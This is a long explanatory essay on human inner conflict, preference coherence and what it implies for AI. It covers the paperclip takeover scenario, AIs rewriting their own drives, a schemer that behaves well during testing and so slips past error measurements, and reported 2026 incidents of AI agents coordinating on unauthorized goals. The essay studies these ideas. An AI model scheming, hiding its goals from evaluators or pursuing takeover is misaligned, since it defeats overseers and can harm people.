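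Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to argue that some preference cycles are real. People tend to decide more slowly and make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If a person chooses A over B 60% of the time, and A also leads among the choices she made within one second, two seconds and every other time limit, they infer that she really prefers A. They applied this method to two older experiments on gambles, with 60 and 30 participants. Among the loops of options where they could infer every preference, an average of 19% in one experiment and 14% in the other were cycles.

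The conclusion that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles depends on an assumption about decision speed. Suppose the advisor answers equally fast wherever she is teaching. Her more frequent choice then leads at every time limit for all three pairs, so the method finds a cycle even though she ranks the places consistently every day. The method rules this case out by assuming that she decides faster between her nearest and farthest places than between places next to each other in her ranking. Many experiments support that assumption in general, but it may not hold for a person who simply picks the building next door.

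If the cycles are real, they count against both a veto committee and any single ranking. They could come from three subagents who vote by majority, or from one person who compares gambles feature by feature and overlooks small differences, as Tversky originally supposed. The most common cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found fit his explanation well. People accepted a series of slightly smaller prizes for slightly better odds, then gave up all the improvement in the odds at once for a much larger prize. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) presents a model of this general kind, which requires orderly choices only when a person considers a single feature.

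### Consistency in budgets

Choices about how to spend a budget offer a broader test. Suppose a shopper has $10 a week. When meat costs $2 a unit and vegetables cost $1, she buys four units of meat and two of vegetables. When the prices are swapped, she buys two units of meat and four of vegetables. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $8, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other, and no utility function fits her choices. Economists score this kind of inconsistency by how much they would have to shrink the budgets to remove it. Here the reduction is 20%, so she scores 0.8 out of 1.

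Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems in which they divided a budget between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Participants were scored on how consistent their choices were, with 1 as a perfect score, and the average was 0.881. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education. A high score doesn't prove good judgment, because someone who always puts everything into the same account scores 1, even when the other account offers more money at the same odds.

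A larger study, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared how consistently 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China chose in a laboratory test and in their meat and vegetable purchases over two years. The average consistency score was 0.941 in the test and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a person's score in one didn't predict their score in the other.

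If each person had her own fixed level of noise, the two scores should have been correlated, but the supermarket scores may be too crude to show a correlation. When Chen and colleagues randomly shuffled each person's spending pattern between budgets, they could tell the real choices from the shuffled ones for 77% of people in the test and only 23% in the supermarket. Shoppers' consistency also varied with the season, the time of day and discounts, as competing bids would predict. But shoppers with a single set of goals might also stock up during a sale or want different food in winter.

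High consistency isn't evidence against subagents either. If every subagent assigns a number to each option and the subagents' weights stay fixed, the weighted total is itself a utility function. A mind that always chooses the option with the highest total will score 1 for consistency, however many subagents it contains. The same is true of Alexander's sums of evidence. Choi and colleagues point out that choices can become inconsistent when something outside the options, such as a reference point, affects their value and changes between decisions. Models based on bids, evidence or a single utility function therefore make the same predictions as long as the weights stay fixed.

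### Keeping the mug

The veto committee's most distinctive prediction is that people keep what they have. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a large chocolate bar, then offered each student a trade. About 90% of each group kept what they were given, although students who could choose either item split almost evenly.

The committee model can also explain a gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose one member thinks a mug is worth $2 and another thinks it is worth $5. The first would veto paying more than $2, and the second would veto selling for less than $5. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler found a similar gap in 1990, when the typical owner of a mug wanted about $5.25 for it and the typical buyer offered less than $3. They attributed this endowment effect to loss aversion, a tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining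 it. A single agent can have that tendency, so the gap doesn't show that a person's choices are made by a committee.

Other economists doubt that owning the mug causes the gap. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) explained the pricing procedure carefully and gave people paid practice, after which the gap for mugs disappeared. It's hard to see why this training would remove a veto. When Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the experiment in 2011, the gap again disappeared for mugs but remained for lottery tickets.

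Experience also affects how willing people are to trade. John List (2003) offered swaps of sports memorabilia to people at a trading-card show. About 45% of dealers swapped, close to the 50% expected if ownership made no difference, but only about 23% of other visitors did. Dealers may have learned what things are worth and stopped suspecting a trick when a stranger offers to trade. This explanation is simpler than the one Wentworth and Lorell could give, that the dealers' subagents had traded away their vetoes.

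In a survey of 3,000 American adults, Jonathan Chapman and colleagues found that the people who would pay the most for a lottery ticket weren't the ones who demanded the most to give it up. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of loss aversion, in which the selling price is a multiple of the buying price. A mind made up of several agents could produce this result, since different agents would set the two prices, but so could a habit of buying low and selling high.

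### Two versions of one question

Sotala says in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* that framing effects weaken when the same people see both wordings. The best-known example, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 for certain and another had a one in three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain one. When the certain programme was instead described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. A 2014 replication with more than 6,000 people found an effect about half as large as the original.

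Keith Stanovich and Richard West (1998) gave both versions to the same students. Most chose the same programme twice, though the wording still had some effect, and students with higher test scores were more consistent. When they later showed each student only one version, test scores made little difference to the wording's effect. Sotala's remark therefore seems right, though some students may have just repeated an answer they remembered. To correct the inconsistency, a person only has to notice it and care about it, and a single agent can do both.

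In a related effect, people quite often choose the gamble they put a lower price on (Braga 2003, *Preference Reversal*). For example, they may choose an 8 in 9 chance of $4 over a 1 in 9 chance of $40, but ask a higher price for the second gamble.

This could be a cycle, or the prices could be misleading. In 1990 Tversky, Paul Slovic and Kahneman distinguished the two by also having people choose between each gamble and a sum of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safer gamble but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $5. She then chooses between each gamble and $3.50. If she takes the long shot over the cash, and the cash over the safer gamble, her choices form a cycle. If she takes the cash over the long shot, her price of $5 was too high. Only about 10% of the reversals were cycles, and overpricing the long shot alone explained about two-thirds.

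Asking people for a price probably draws their attention to the $40. Sotala could describe this as a cue that strengthens one subsystem's bid, but the data also fit a single agent who starts from the most noticeable number and doesn't adjust far enough.

### Plans that change

Many studies of impatience ask people on a single day about rewards at different delays. To show that plans reverse, researchers have to ask the same people again later. Yoram Halevy (2015) did this with money. About half the participants kept to their earlier choices. Of those who didn't, about half had shown no special preference for immediate money on any one day, so the pull of a nearby reward can't easily explain why they changed their minds, though a change in mood or circumstances could.

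The successive-selves model has more support from experiments with chores than from experiments with money. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) had students divide tedious computer tasks between two dates, first a week before the earlier date and then again on that date. The second time, the students assigned about 9% less work to the earlier date than they had planned. The same students hardly shifted their choices this way when they divided money. Maud's case is more like the chores, since getting up is immediately unpleasant.

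Hunger can change a plan even when the delay stays the same. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Among workers who would receive it just after lunch, 42% of those who chose while hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who chose while full. Discounting can't explain the difference, because both groups had to wait a week. The difference could come from competing bids among subagents, or from a single agent who wrongly expects to be as hungry next week as she is now.

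### An experiment to separate the models

Most of these studies varied one influence at a time, which is why so many models fit their results. A better experiment would vary several influences in the same people. Suppose 150 students who are behind with their coursework visit a laboratory once a week for twelve weeks. At each visit they choose between an hour of coursework and an hour of videos. Just before choosing, they say which option they judge better, all things considered.

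The first eight visits cover every combination of three conditions, in random order: whether the experimenter assigns coursework or videos, whether students' phones are on the desk or in a locker, and whether the choice is for that hour or the same hour next week. Students may ask to switch from the assigned activity. They also make each choice twice, with other questions in between, so that researchers can see how often answers change for no reason.

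The veto committee model predicts that students will keep whichever hour the experimenter assigned. The successive selves model predicts that they will choose videos more often for today than for next week, whether or not the phone is in sight. The competing bids model predicts that they will choose videos more often when the phone is in sight, even for next week. If the students are single agents with noise, their answers should vary, but none of the conditions should shift the average.

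The last four visits test whether different sources of support for an action add up. Students get a small payment for doing coursework, a reminder of the deadline, both, or neither. If the brain weighs total evidence, both should work better than either alone. If the strongest bid wins, as in McHaffie's model of the basal ganglia, the weaker of the two should add nothing. Sotala's version lets several subsystems support the same action, so it would be hard to distinguish from Alexander's in this test.

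Asking students which option they judge better would help distinguish subagents from limited attention. If the phone makes students judge that videos are better, it may only have distracted them from their reasons for working. If they still judge coursework better but choose videos, a habit or a subagent is the more likely cause. Taking the videos away without warning could then help distinguish a habit from a subagent, as leaving Sotala's phone at home would.

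## Human inner conflict as evidence about AI

Humans are the most capable general agents that evolution has produced, and they still press snooze when they think they should get up. Some writers infer that a highly capable AI may have inner conflicts too. Many scenarios of AI catastrophe assume instead that the AI consistently pursues a single goal. In the best-known one, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows governments because controlling the world would let it make more. An AI whose parts kept undoing one another's work might never gain that control.

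The argument generalises from one species, so it depends on why people have inner conflicts. If every complex mind needs conflicting parts, AI will have the same trouble, but it may not if the causes lie in human bodies and social life.

### Where division might come from

Sotala responded in 2023 to a claim that no sufficiently complex system can pursue a unified goal. He thought the problem was real. A mind has to set each subagent's priority in each situation, and he doubted that anyone could calculate the right settings beforehand, because they depend on the environment. Evolution found the human settings by trial and error, and they still fail badly in many people.

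Suppose an AI that plans to take over the world gives most of its priority to a subsystem working on nanotechnology, which becomes absorbed in details that no longer matter to the plan. If the other subsystems can't change the priorities, the AI will keep thinking about nanotechnology. If they can, each has a reason to seize control and keep it. Minsky saw the same danger in letting a mental agent called Work switch off another called Sleep.

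But Sotala also thought that some human inner conflict was an adaptation to other people. A child who is punished for a trait benefits from hiding it while still wanting to express it in private. An AI trained for a single goal would have no such incentive, though a chatbot trained to give socially acceptable answers might. He concluded that the first superintelligent AI would probably be too divided to take over the world. This gave him little comfort, because AI could become far more unified than people, and one of many developers would eventually succeed.

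One reader suggested that training might merge the subagents, or leave only one planner with goals, which would use the rest as tools, much as a biologist uses a protein-folding program. Sotala replied that specialised parts are more efficient than a single bottleneck, so a realistic mind would keep them. That is a good reason to expect specialised processes, but as with Dehaene's processors, it doesn't show that they would have goals of their own.

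Developers train AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander expects this to produce something like reflexes first and a planning module later. At first the planner would be worse than the reflexes at most things, so the AI would learn to rely mainly on the reflexes. Further training should shift the balance toward the planner, but the reflexes might still override it in some situations. He thinks single-minded AIs will probably arrive eventually, but weak-willed ones may come first.

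This resembles Daw's rule for planning and habit and, as an account of subagents, has the same limitation. The reflexes and the planner would have learned from the same training signal, so they could produce different actions without having different goals. The AI would still be akratic if it judged the plan better but acted on the reflex.

### Would a capable AI repair itself?

Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect pressure against internal division in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one child but refuses $10,000 for hygiene training that would save 100 patients, moving money from the transplant to the training would save more people. An administrator who takes every such opportunity must act as if each life had a consistent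 price, apart from complications when an option is too large for the remaining budget.

Yudkowsky points out that this proves nothing about how the administrator thinks. Two departments that traded with each other at a common price would behave the same way, so the argument is against waste, whether or not a mind has parts. He also grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But a powerful AI would still look coherent to us if its remaining mistakes were too subtle for people to notice.

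AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes several ways this pressure could act, including through an agent's incentive to reform its own incoherent preferences and through the process that creates the agent, such as deliberate design or selection for success. That process can make an agent more coherent without the agent reflecting on itself. This is also easier to observe today, since developers already train AI systems to finish long tasks.

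Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the first route in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They expect AIs eventually to understand and rewrite themselves, or to build successors that can. An AI might then have to resolve a conflict between, say, a drive that leads it to inflame people's psychosis and another that leads it to make things up. It would do so using whatever other drives governed its reflection. They compare such an AI to a serial killer, who would probably become more dangerous rather than kinder if he gained more discipline.

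If they are right, an AI's inner conflict protects people only until the AI can resolve it. Human akrasia is weak evidence against this, because people often notice their inconsistencies and want to remove them. Maud knows that she presses snooze, but she can't directly change whatever in her brain makes her do it. Techniques such as internal double crux are slow and uncertain substitutes for that ability.

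Editing might not end the conflict cleanly, though. The part that did the editing would have a stake in the dispute, as Lena did when she tried to settle the conflict between her thesis and her evenings. Editing also need not produce a single utility function. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid losing what it values. Its parts could also keep separate aims and bargain, through contracts like Wentworth and Lorell's or the stable alliances that some alignment researchers call coalitional agency.

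*Contra “Strong Coherence”* asks why humans, animals and sophisticated AI models aren't strongly coherent if rich environments favour coherence. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that none of them can yet rewrite itself, but then little about present systems could count against his prediction. The claim that training favours coherence is easier to test, because it implies that more capable models should already be more coherent.

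### The hot mess theory

The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. To test it, he had four volunteers list 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis.

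The raters judged the more intelligent members of each group less coherent, whether the group was living creatures, organisations or AI models. They also considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested another explanation for the pattern. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of the crow's actions.

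The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question had several parts. They had to judge how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behaviour, how self-consistent its goals were, and how free it was of self-undermining behaviour. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the first two parts favour anything with a simple goal, so a thermostat outranks Google. Only the last part concerns purposes that work against each other. The commenter's example was someone who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment, which describes Maud much better than a company with many products.

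Even if the theory is true, a less coherent agent can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effectiveness is roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effectiveness of 30.

A reply to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argued that people dominate other species even though they sabotage themselves. It also objected that AI develops so differently from animals that a trend among animals may not extend to AI. The survey did include AI models, but it measured only people's opinions of them.

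### Inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave AI models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average result is from the correct one. Variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. The team defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all its error comes from scatter.

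One set of tasks involved repairing software, and the team recorded which tests the repaired code passed. Suppose a repair has to pass four tests and scores 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. Three hypothetical models might do as follows:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Fails the fourth test every time | Fails one random test every time | Fails one random test in a tenth of attempts |
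| Bias² | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0006 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.0244 |
| Total error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 75% | 97.5% |

Model B passes each test 75% of the time, so its average score on each is 0.25 too low, which squares to 0.0625. The variance for each test is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Models A and B are equally good at the job, but only A's failures are predictable.

The real models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They repaired software and answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. Their errors were more incoherent on tasks where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain much of this. But when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same science question or repair, the longer attempts were also more incoherent, though about as accurate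 as the shorter ones.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on general knowledge questions. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers think the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

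Averaging several answers reduced variance, as statistical theory predicts, but an agent that has taken an irreversible action can't average it with other attempts. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced AIs to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently, unless developers mistakenly rewarded that goal during training.

The measure used in the experiments can't detect conflicting goals. Eric, the most divided person in Sotala's examples, agrees to every request because his protector always outbids his planner. He would score 0 because his behaviour is perfectly consistent. An archer with one goal but an unsteady hand could score close to 1. The experiments therefore bear only indirectly on whether an AI would have subagents or suffer from akrasia.

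### The dispute over the paper

A LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent even if it rarely failed. Model C, for example, makes a tenth as many mistakes as Model B but scores higher on incoherence, though nobody would call it more of a mess.

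Members of the "Hot Mess" team replied in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One conceded that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also revised the summary on Anthropic's blog, parts of which one member called sloppy. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the programme of ICLR, a machine learning conference, still uses "incoherence", but a later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

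The two sides also disagreed about the effect of model size. The critic counted individual experiments and found that in most of them, coherence stayed the same or rose as models grew. A team member replied that intelligence and incoherence rose together in two of the paper's three settings. Those two were Sohl-Dickstein's survey and the small networks imitating a procedure, while the third, which tested actual language models, had mixed results. The critic therefore has the better case on size. The finding about longer reasoning is much stronger, and the critic didn't dispute it.

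Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Among all possible systems that change over time, those that optimise one fixed goal are extremely rare, so a developer is unlikely to get one without considerable effort. The critic replied that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. A team member agreed and said the point was that every useful property takes work. On that reading, the argument is no reason to think coherence is harder to train than any other useful property.

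It is also unclear whether bias resembles misalignment. A small network that stops short of the minimum has a large bias because it lacks ability, not because it is pursuing another goal. The critic complained that the paper assumes away AIs that scheme against their developers. A team member answered that a schemer would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, which would appear as bias. That is true once the schemer acts, but one that behaved well during testing would make few errors of either kind, so these measurements would miss it.

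All the commercial models in the study date from 2025, and current ones can carry out much longer tasks. AI can still fail through scattered errors, but in incidents during 2026, groups of AI agents pursued unauthorized goals together and stayed coordinated long enough to do harm.

### Consistent preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, across many pairs, and then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers, allowing for some random variation. The fit was better for more capable models, which also had fewer cyclic preferences. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

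This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because an agent with stable goals can still make inconsistent mistakes, just as a student can want good marks all year and make different mistakes in every exam. Mazeika and colleagues measured something closer to the formal sense of coherence, and their result is evidence against the view that greater capability makes an AI's goals less coherent.

Critics objected to the forced choice between two outcomes. The woman who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album would still have to pick one, and her answer would go into the utility function as if she had compared them. A method that forces a model to choose can't show whether its preferences are complete. Models' answers can also change with the wording or the order of the options.

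A good fit to a model's answers doesn't show how many parts of the model produced them. A model that picks one outcome 70% of the time may have a single noisy ranking, or it may answer from different points of view on different occasions.

Neither study tested for akrasia, which would require comparing what a model judges best with what it then does. Researchers could ask a model to choose between two ways of doing a long task, then check whether it departs from its choice while still endorsing it. If Alexander is right, such departures should become rarer with further training, and when they happen, the model should mostly revert to what it learned to do first.

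### Several voices in one model

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and this can look more like inner dialogue. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe research that two of them did with others on two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' chains of thought contained debates among distinct perspectives that questioned, checked and reconciled one another's claims. The researchers call this a "society of thought".

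Nobody had trained the models to do this. Conversational behaviour increased when developers rewarded models only for reasoning accurately. The researchers also prompted and amplified the conversations, and they report that their structure accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. If so, a single model may reason better by dividing its work among several points of view.

These voices may not be subagents with goals. They are more like the rules that multiply 12 by 13 in Sotala's model than like Eric's protectors, because training rewards them all for the same correct answer. A novelist can write an argument between two characters without wanting what either of them wants. Eby's warning about a brain that can imitate characters applies even better to an actual chatbot. To show a conflict of goals, researchers would need to find a voice that kept steering the model towards its own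 outcome after losing the argument.

Disagreement among the voices seems to help these models. This weakens the case for expecting a divided AI to be less capable just because people often find disagreement between their parts an obstacle. Evans and colleagues go further and describe conflict as a resource. They suggest that future agents could use it by creating copies of themselves, giving them different parts of a problem and recombining the results. An AI built that way would have many parts and might be very good at getting things done.

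## Combining conflicting drives into one set of values

Disagreement can help a mind whose parts want the same thing, but Lena's two sides want different things. The dialogue in *Internal Double Crux* may correct her mistaken beliefs, but she still has to decide how much to value a doctorate relative to free evenings. Anyone who wants an AI to serve Lena's values has the same problem, because she doesn't have a single set of values to give it.

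### What Fred would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is to take box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was, so a friend who gives him box A hasn't helped him.

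Yudkowsky proposed that the first task of a very powerful AI should be to work out the volition of humanity as a whole. The AI would estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", taking into account how people influence one another as they grow up together. It would then act where the resulting wishes agreed.

The wish to be a different person matters most for a divided mind. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to be free of it one day. That hope would strengthen over the years, and if his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

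How far the AI should act on such a conclusion depends on three things. Spread is how unpredictable the person's future wishes are. Muddle is how much they contradict one another, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as he is now. All three should weaken the case for doing something much more than the case for leaving something alone. For example, an 80% chance that our incomprehensible future selves will adore cheesecake would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it today, but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have.

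Fred is an easy case because the side of him that wants to change the other is also the better side. A harder case is a gentle man who admires ruthless people and wishes he were one. Making him more the person he wished he were would strengthen his worst side. More knowledge and thought might make that wish fade, but they might not. Yudkowsky admitted he was unsure that extrapolation would bring out the best in human nature.

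### Armstrong's weights

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to build a person's values from her current preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that an AI would do most of the inference of those preferences, while people would supply the right assumptions.

An AI needs assumptions to work out what someone wants, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. Maud may snooze because she wants to sleep, or she may want to get up but fail. Armstrong cites a proof that behaviour can't settle such questions, even if we favour simple explanations. He therefore looks for preferences in the person's mental models. A partial preference compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, and has a weight that reflects how strongly the person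 feels about it. People aren't thinking about most of their preferences at any given time, so the AI would consider how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions are short because longer questioning might create preferences the person didn't have before.

The AI would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and put them on a common scale. Before adding them up, it would adjust their weights according to her preferences about her own preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes this as working from the top level down and updating the procedure after each level.

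Suppose a man wants to visit his sister abroad, with a weight of 5, but fears flying, with a weight of 6, so the total is against the trip. He also wishes he weren't afraid. If this wish halves the weight of the fear to 3, the total favours going. If the wish is weaker and reduces the fear only to 5.5, he stays at home. In Armstrong's scheme, a preference about preferences can therefore change the weight of another preference but doesn't automatically override it.

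Armstrong thinks two preferences are rarely so opposed that no compromise exists. For example, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play violent online games. He wants the combined preferences to form a utility function because he expects utility functions to stay more stable than other kinds of preferences when an agent modifies itself. He gave the whole approach at least a 10% chance of being a possible route to safe AI.

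One reader valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and doubted that standard machine learning could extend this preference. Another pointed out that the AI would have no "actual preferences" to check its answer against, so it could only try to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong's view is similar, since he says he is constructing a person's values rather than discovering them. He also expects that almost everyone would say a machine was wrong if it told them what they truly preferred.

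### What a weight can hide

A weight shows how strongly someone wants something but not why. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that people can resolve an inner conflict only by finding out what each part wants and fears.

Ngo's example is someone torn between giving more to charity and spending more on holidays with friends. The part of her that wants to give may be afraid that people will think she is selfish, and the part that wants the holidays may be afraid that she won't seem cool enough. If she weighed the two wishes by their current strength, she would partly be weighing two fears about her reputation. Ngo thinks evidence against those fears can dissolve the conflict through memory reconsolidation. Forcing one side to give in tends to make it resist more later, although he doesn't think the right amount of self-coercion is zero.

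A part's fears can be hard to find, because admitting one gives the other part something to use against it. When a part won't answer, Ngo recommends asking what would make it feel safer, instead of arguing with it. He also admits that it may be hard to tell whether you are listening to a part or inventing one, which was one of Eby's worries about talking to parts.

Listening like this is one way to find out what a person would want if she knew more, because she may not know all her own motives. It makes sense to listen before assigning weights, because a weight measured while she is frightened may be wrong once the fear has gone. But listening can't settle every conflict. If both fears disappear and she still wants both to give away and to spend the same $1,000, she needs a rule for dividing it.

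### Adding and multiplying

Suppose Lena has ten spare hours a week and spends *x* of them on her thesis and the rest on free time. Each drive values all its hours equally, but an hour of thesis work counts double. If she adds the two values, the total is

2*x* + (10 − *x*) = 10 + *x*,

which is largest when *x* is 10. The thesis gets every hour, and it would still get every hour if thesis work counted only 1% more than free time. If she multiplies the values instead, she gets

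2*x*(10 − *x*),

which is largest when *x* is 5. Counting thesis work double, or a hundred times over, multiplies every possible result by the same number, so it doesn't change which is largest.

To add, Lena has to know how much free time is worth an hour of work. Nobody has a way to measure this, and the weights in Sotala's model have the same problem. Multiplying avoids it, but if the thesis matters twice as much, the product doesn't reflect that. Lena could include the difference as exponents. The weighted product *x*^(2/3) × (10 − *x*)^(1/3) is largest when the thesis gets 6 hours and 40 minutes.

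Adding doesn't have to produce an all-or-nothing split either. If each extra hour is worth less than the one before, she might maximise 2√*x* + √(10 − *x*), which gives the thesis eight hours. That result depends on giving the thesis double weight, and with equal weights it would get five hours.

The mathematician John Nash derived the product rule in his 1950 theory of bargaining. He multiplied together the sides' gains over what each would get if bargaining failed. So far I have assumed that both sides of Lena would get nothing in that case. Suppose instead that she would spend four hours relaxing and six dithering over her thesis. The free-time side would get four hours without a deal, so the product is 2*x*(10 − *x* − 4), which is largest when *x* is 3. Free time now gets seven hours because that side does better from a deadlock. This may describe procrastination realistically, but it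 is a poor reason to think that free time deserves seven hours.

The result also depends on how many parts we count. If the wish for free time is two wishes, one for reading and one for television, and each counts as a full party, the product gives each of the three parts 3 hours and 20 minutes. The thesis then loses a third of its time only because the description of Lena's mind is more detailed. Dividing free time's original exponent between the two wishes avoids this.

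### A coin toss that beats both options

In 2022 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed a related approach called geometric rationality. It often uses products and geometric averages where standard decision theory uses sums and ordinary averages.

Suppose Lena has one free evening that she can't divide, and she works on her thesis with probability *p*. On average, the thesis gets *p* evenings and free time gets 1 − *p*, so their product is *p*(1 − *p*). The product is 0 if either side is certain to get the evening, and 0.25 if she tosses a fair coin. By this rule, the toss is better than either of its outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility can never rank a toss above both its outcomes, because it values the toss at the average of their values.

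Lena's rule breaks the independence axiom of utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between two lotteries that differ only in which of those options they contain. Lena's rule gives a guaranteed evening of work and a guaranteed evening of free time the same score, 0. A coin toss that leads to work either way also scores 0. But if tails leads to free time instead, the score rises to 0.25.

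Garrabrant rejects the axiom because an agent should be able to commit to fairness between the interests it combines. But if the coin lands on work, a certain evening of work again scores 0 and another toss would score 0.25, so under the rule Lena should keep tossing forever. She can stop only if she still counts the chance free time had before the coin landed. The side of her that wants free time must therefore honour an agreement made before the toss, which is just what an akratic person finds hard.

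### Agents made of agents

The same questions arise for companies made of departments and departments made of people. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit calls for a general mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. He proposes treating a group as an agent when doing so helps predict its behavior. He wants the theory to represent the whole and its parts as the same kind of thing, and to describe conflicts between levels, such as a company gaining power at its employees' expense.

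Kulveit compares the present with the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each knew something about conflict but had no common mathematics for it. He also has a practical interest in inner conflict. He says some people have an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, whereas he tries to get his own desires to trust the whole. Ideally, the theory would be precise enough to define what being kind to one's own parts means.

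He doesn't have such a theory yet, but he sees promise in active inference, a neuroscience theory he explains in an interview, Filan's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). It holds that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and when a prediction is wrong, it can change either the prediction or the world. Someone who predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea can make this true by picking one up. A goal is a prediction that stays fixed even when the evidence is against it, such as the prediction of a normal body temperature. People also learn predictions that work like goals, so someone who expects to be wearing a sweater outside picks it up on the way out. Sotala's account of craving uses a similar idea. The theory suits Kulveit's purpose because it treats beliefs and goals as the same kind of thing, although he notes that its account of action is more controversial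 than its account of perception.

A reader of *Hierarchical Agency* suggested that a set of agents counts as a single agent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make its choice the uniquely best one. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss, perhaps so that the other can't predict the result. Together they produce four results with equal probability. No goal could make that better than every alternative, since the average value of the four results can't be higher than the value of the best one, so the two players don't count as a single agent. By the same test, Lena wouldn't count as a single agent if she settled her conflicts with fair coin tosses, even if both her sides had good reasons to agree to them.

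### Ngo's coalitions

Ngo proposed his own theory, coalitional agency, in 2025. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible, considering whether to merge into one agent. If the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give all the cake to whichever of them has more weight. If they have equal weight, it won't care who gets the cake. Ngo thinks they would do better to agree on a procedure in which each does best by acting honestly, such as having one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. If Lena's thesis side divided her ten hours into two blocks and her free-time side chose first, the thesis side would do best to make the blocks equal, and nobody would need to know how much either side cared.

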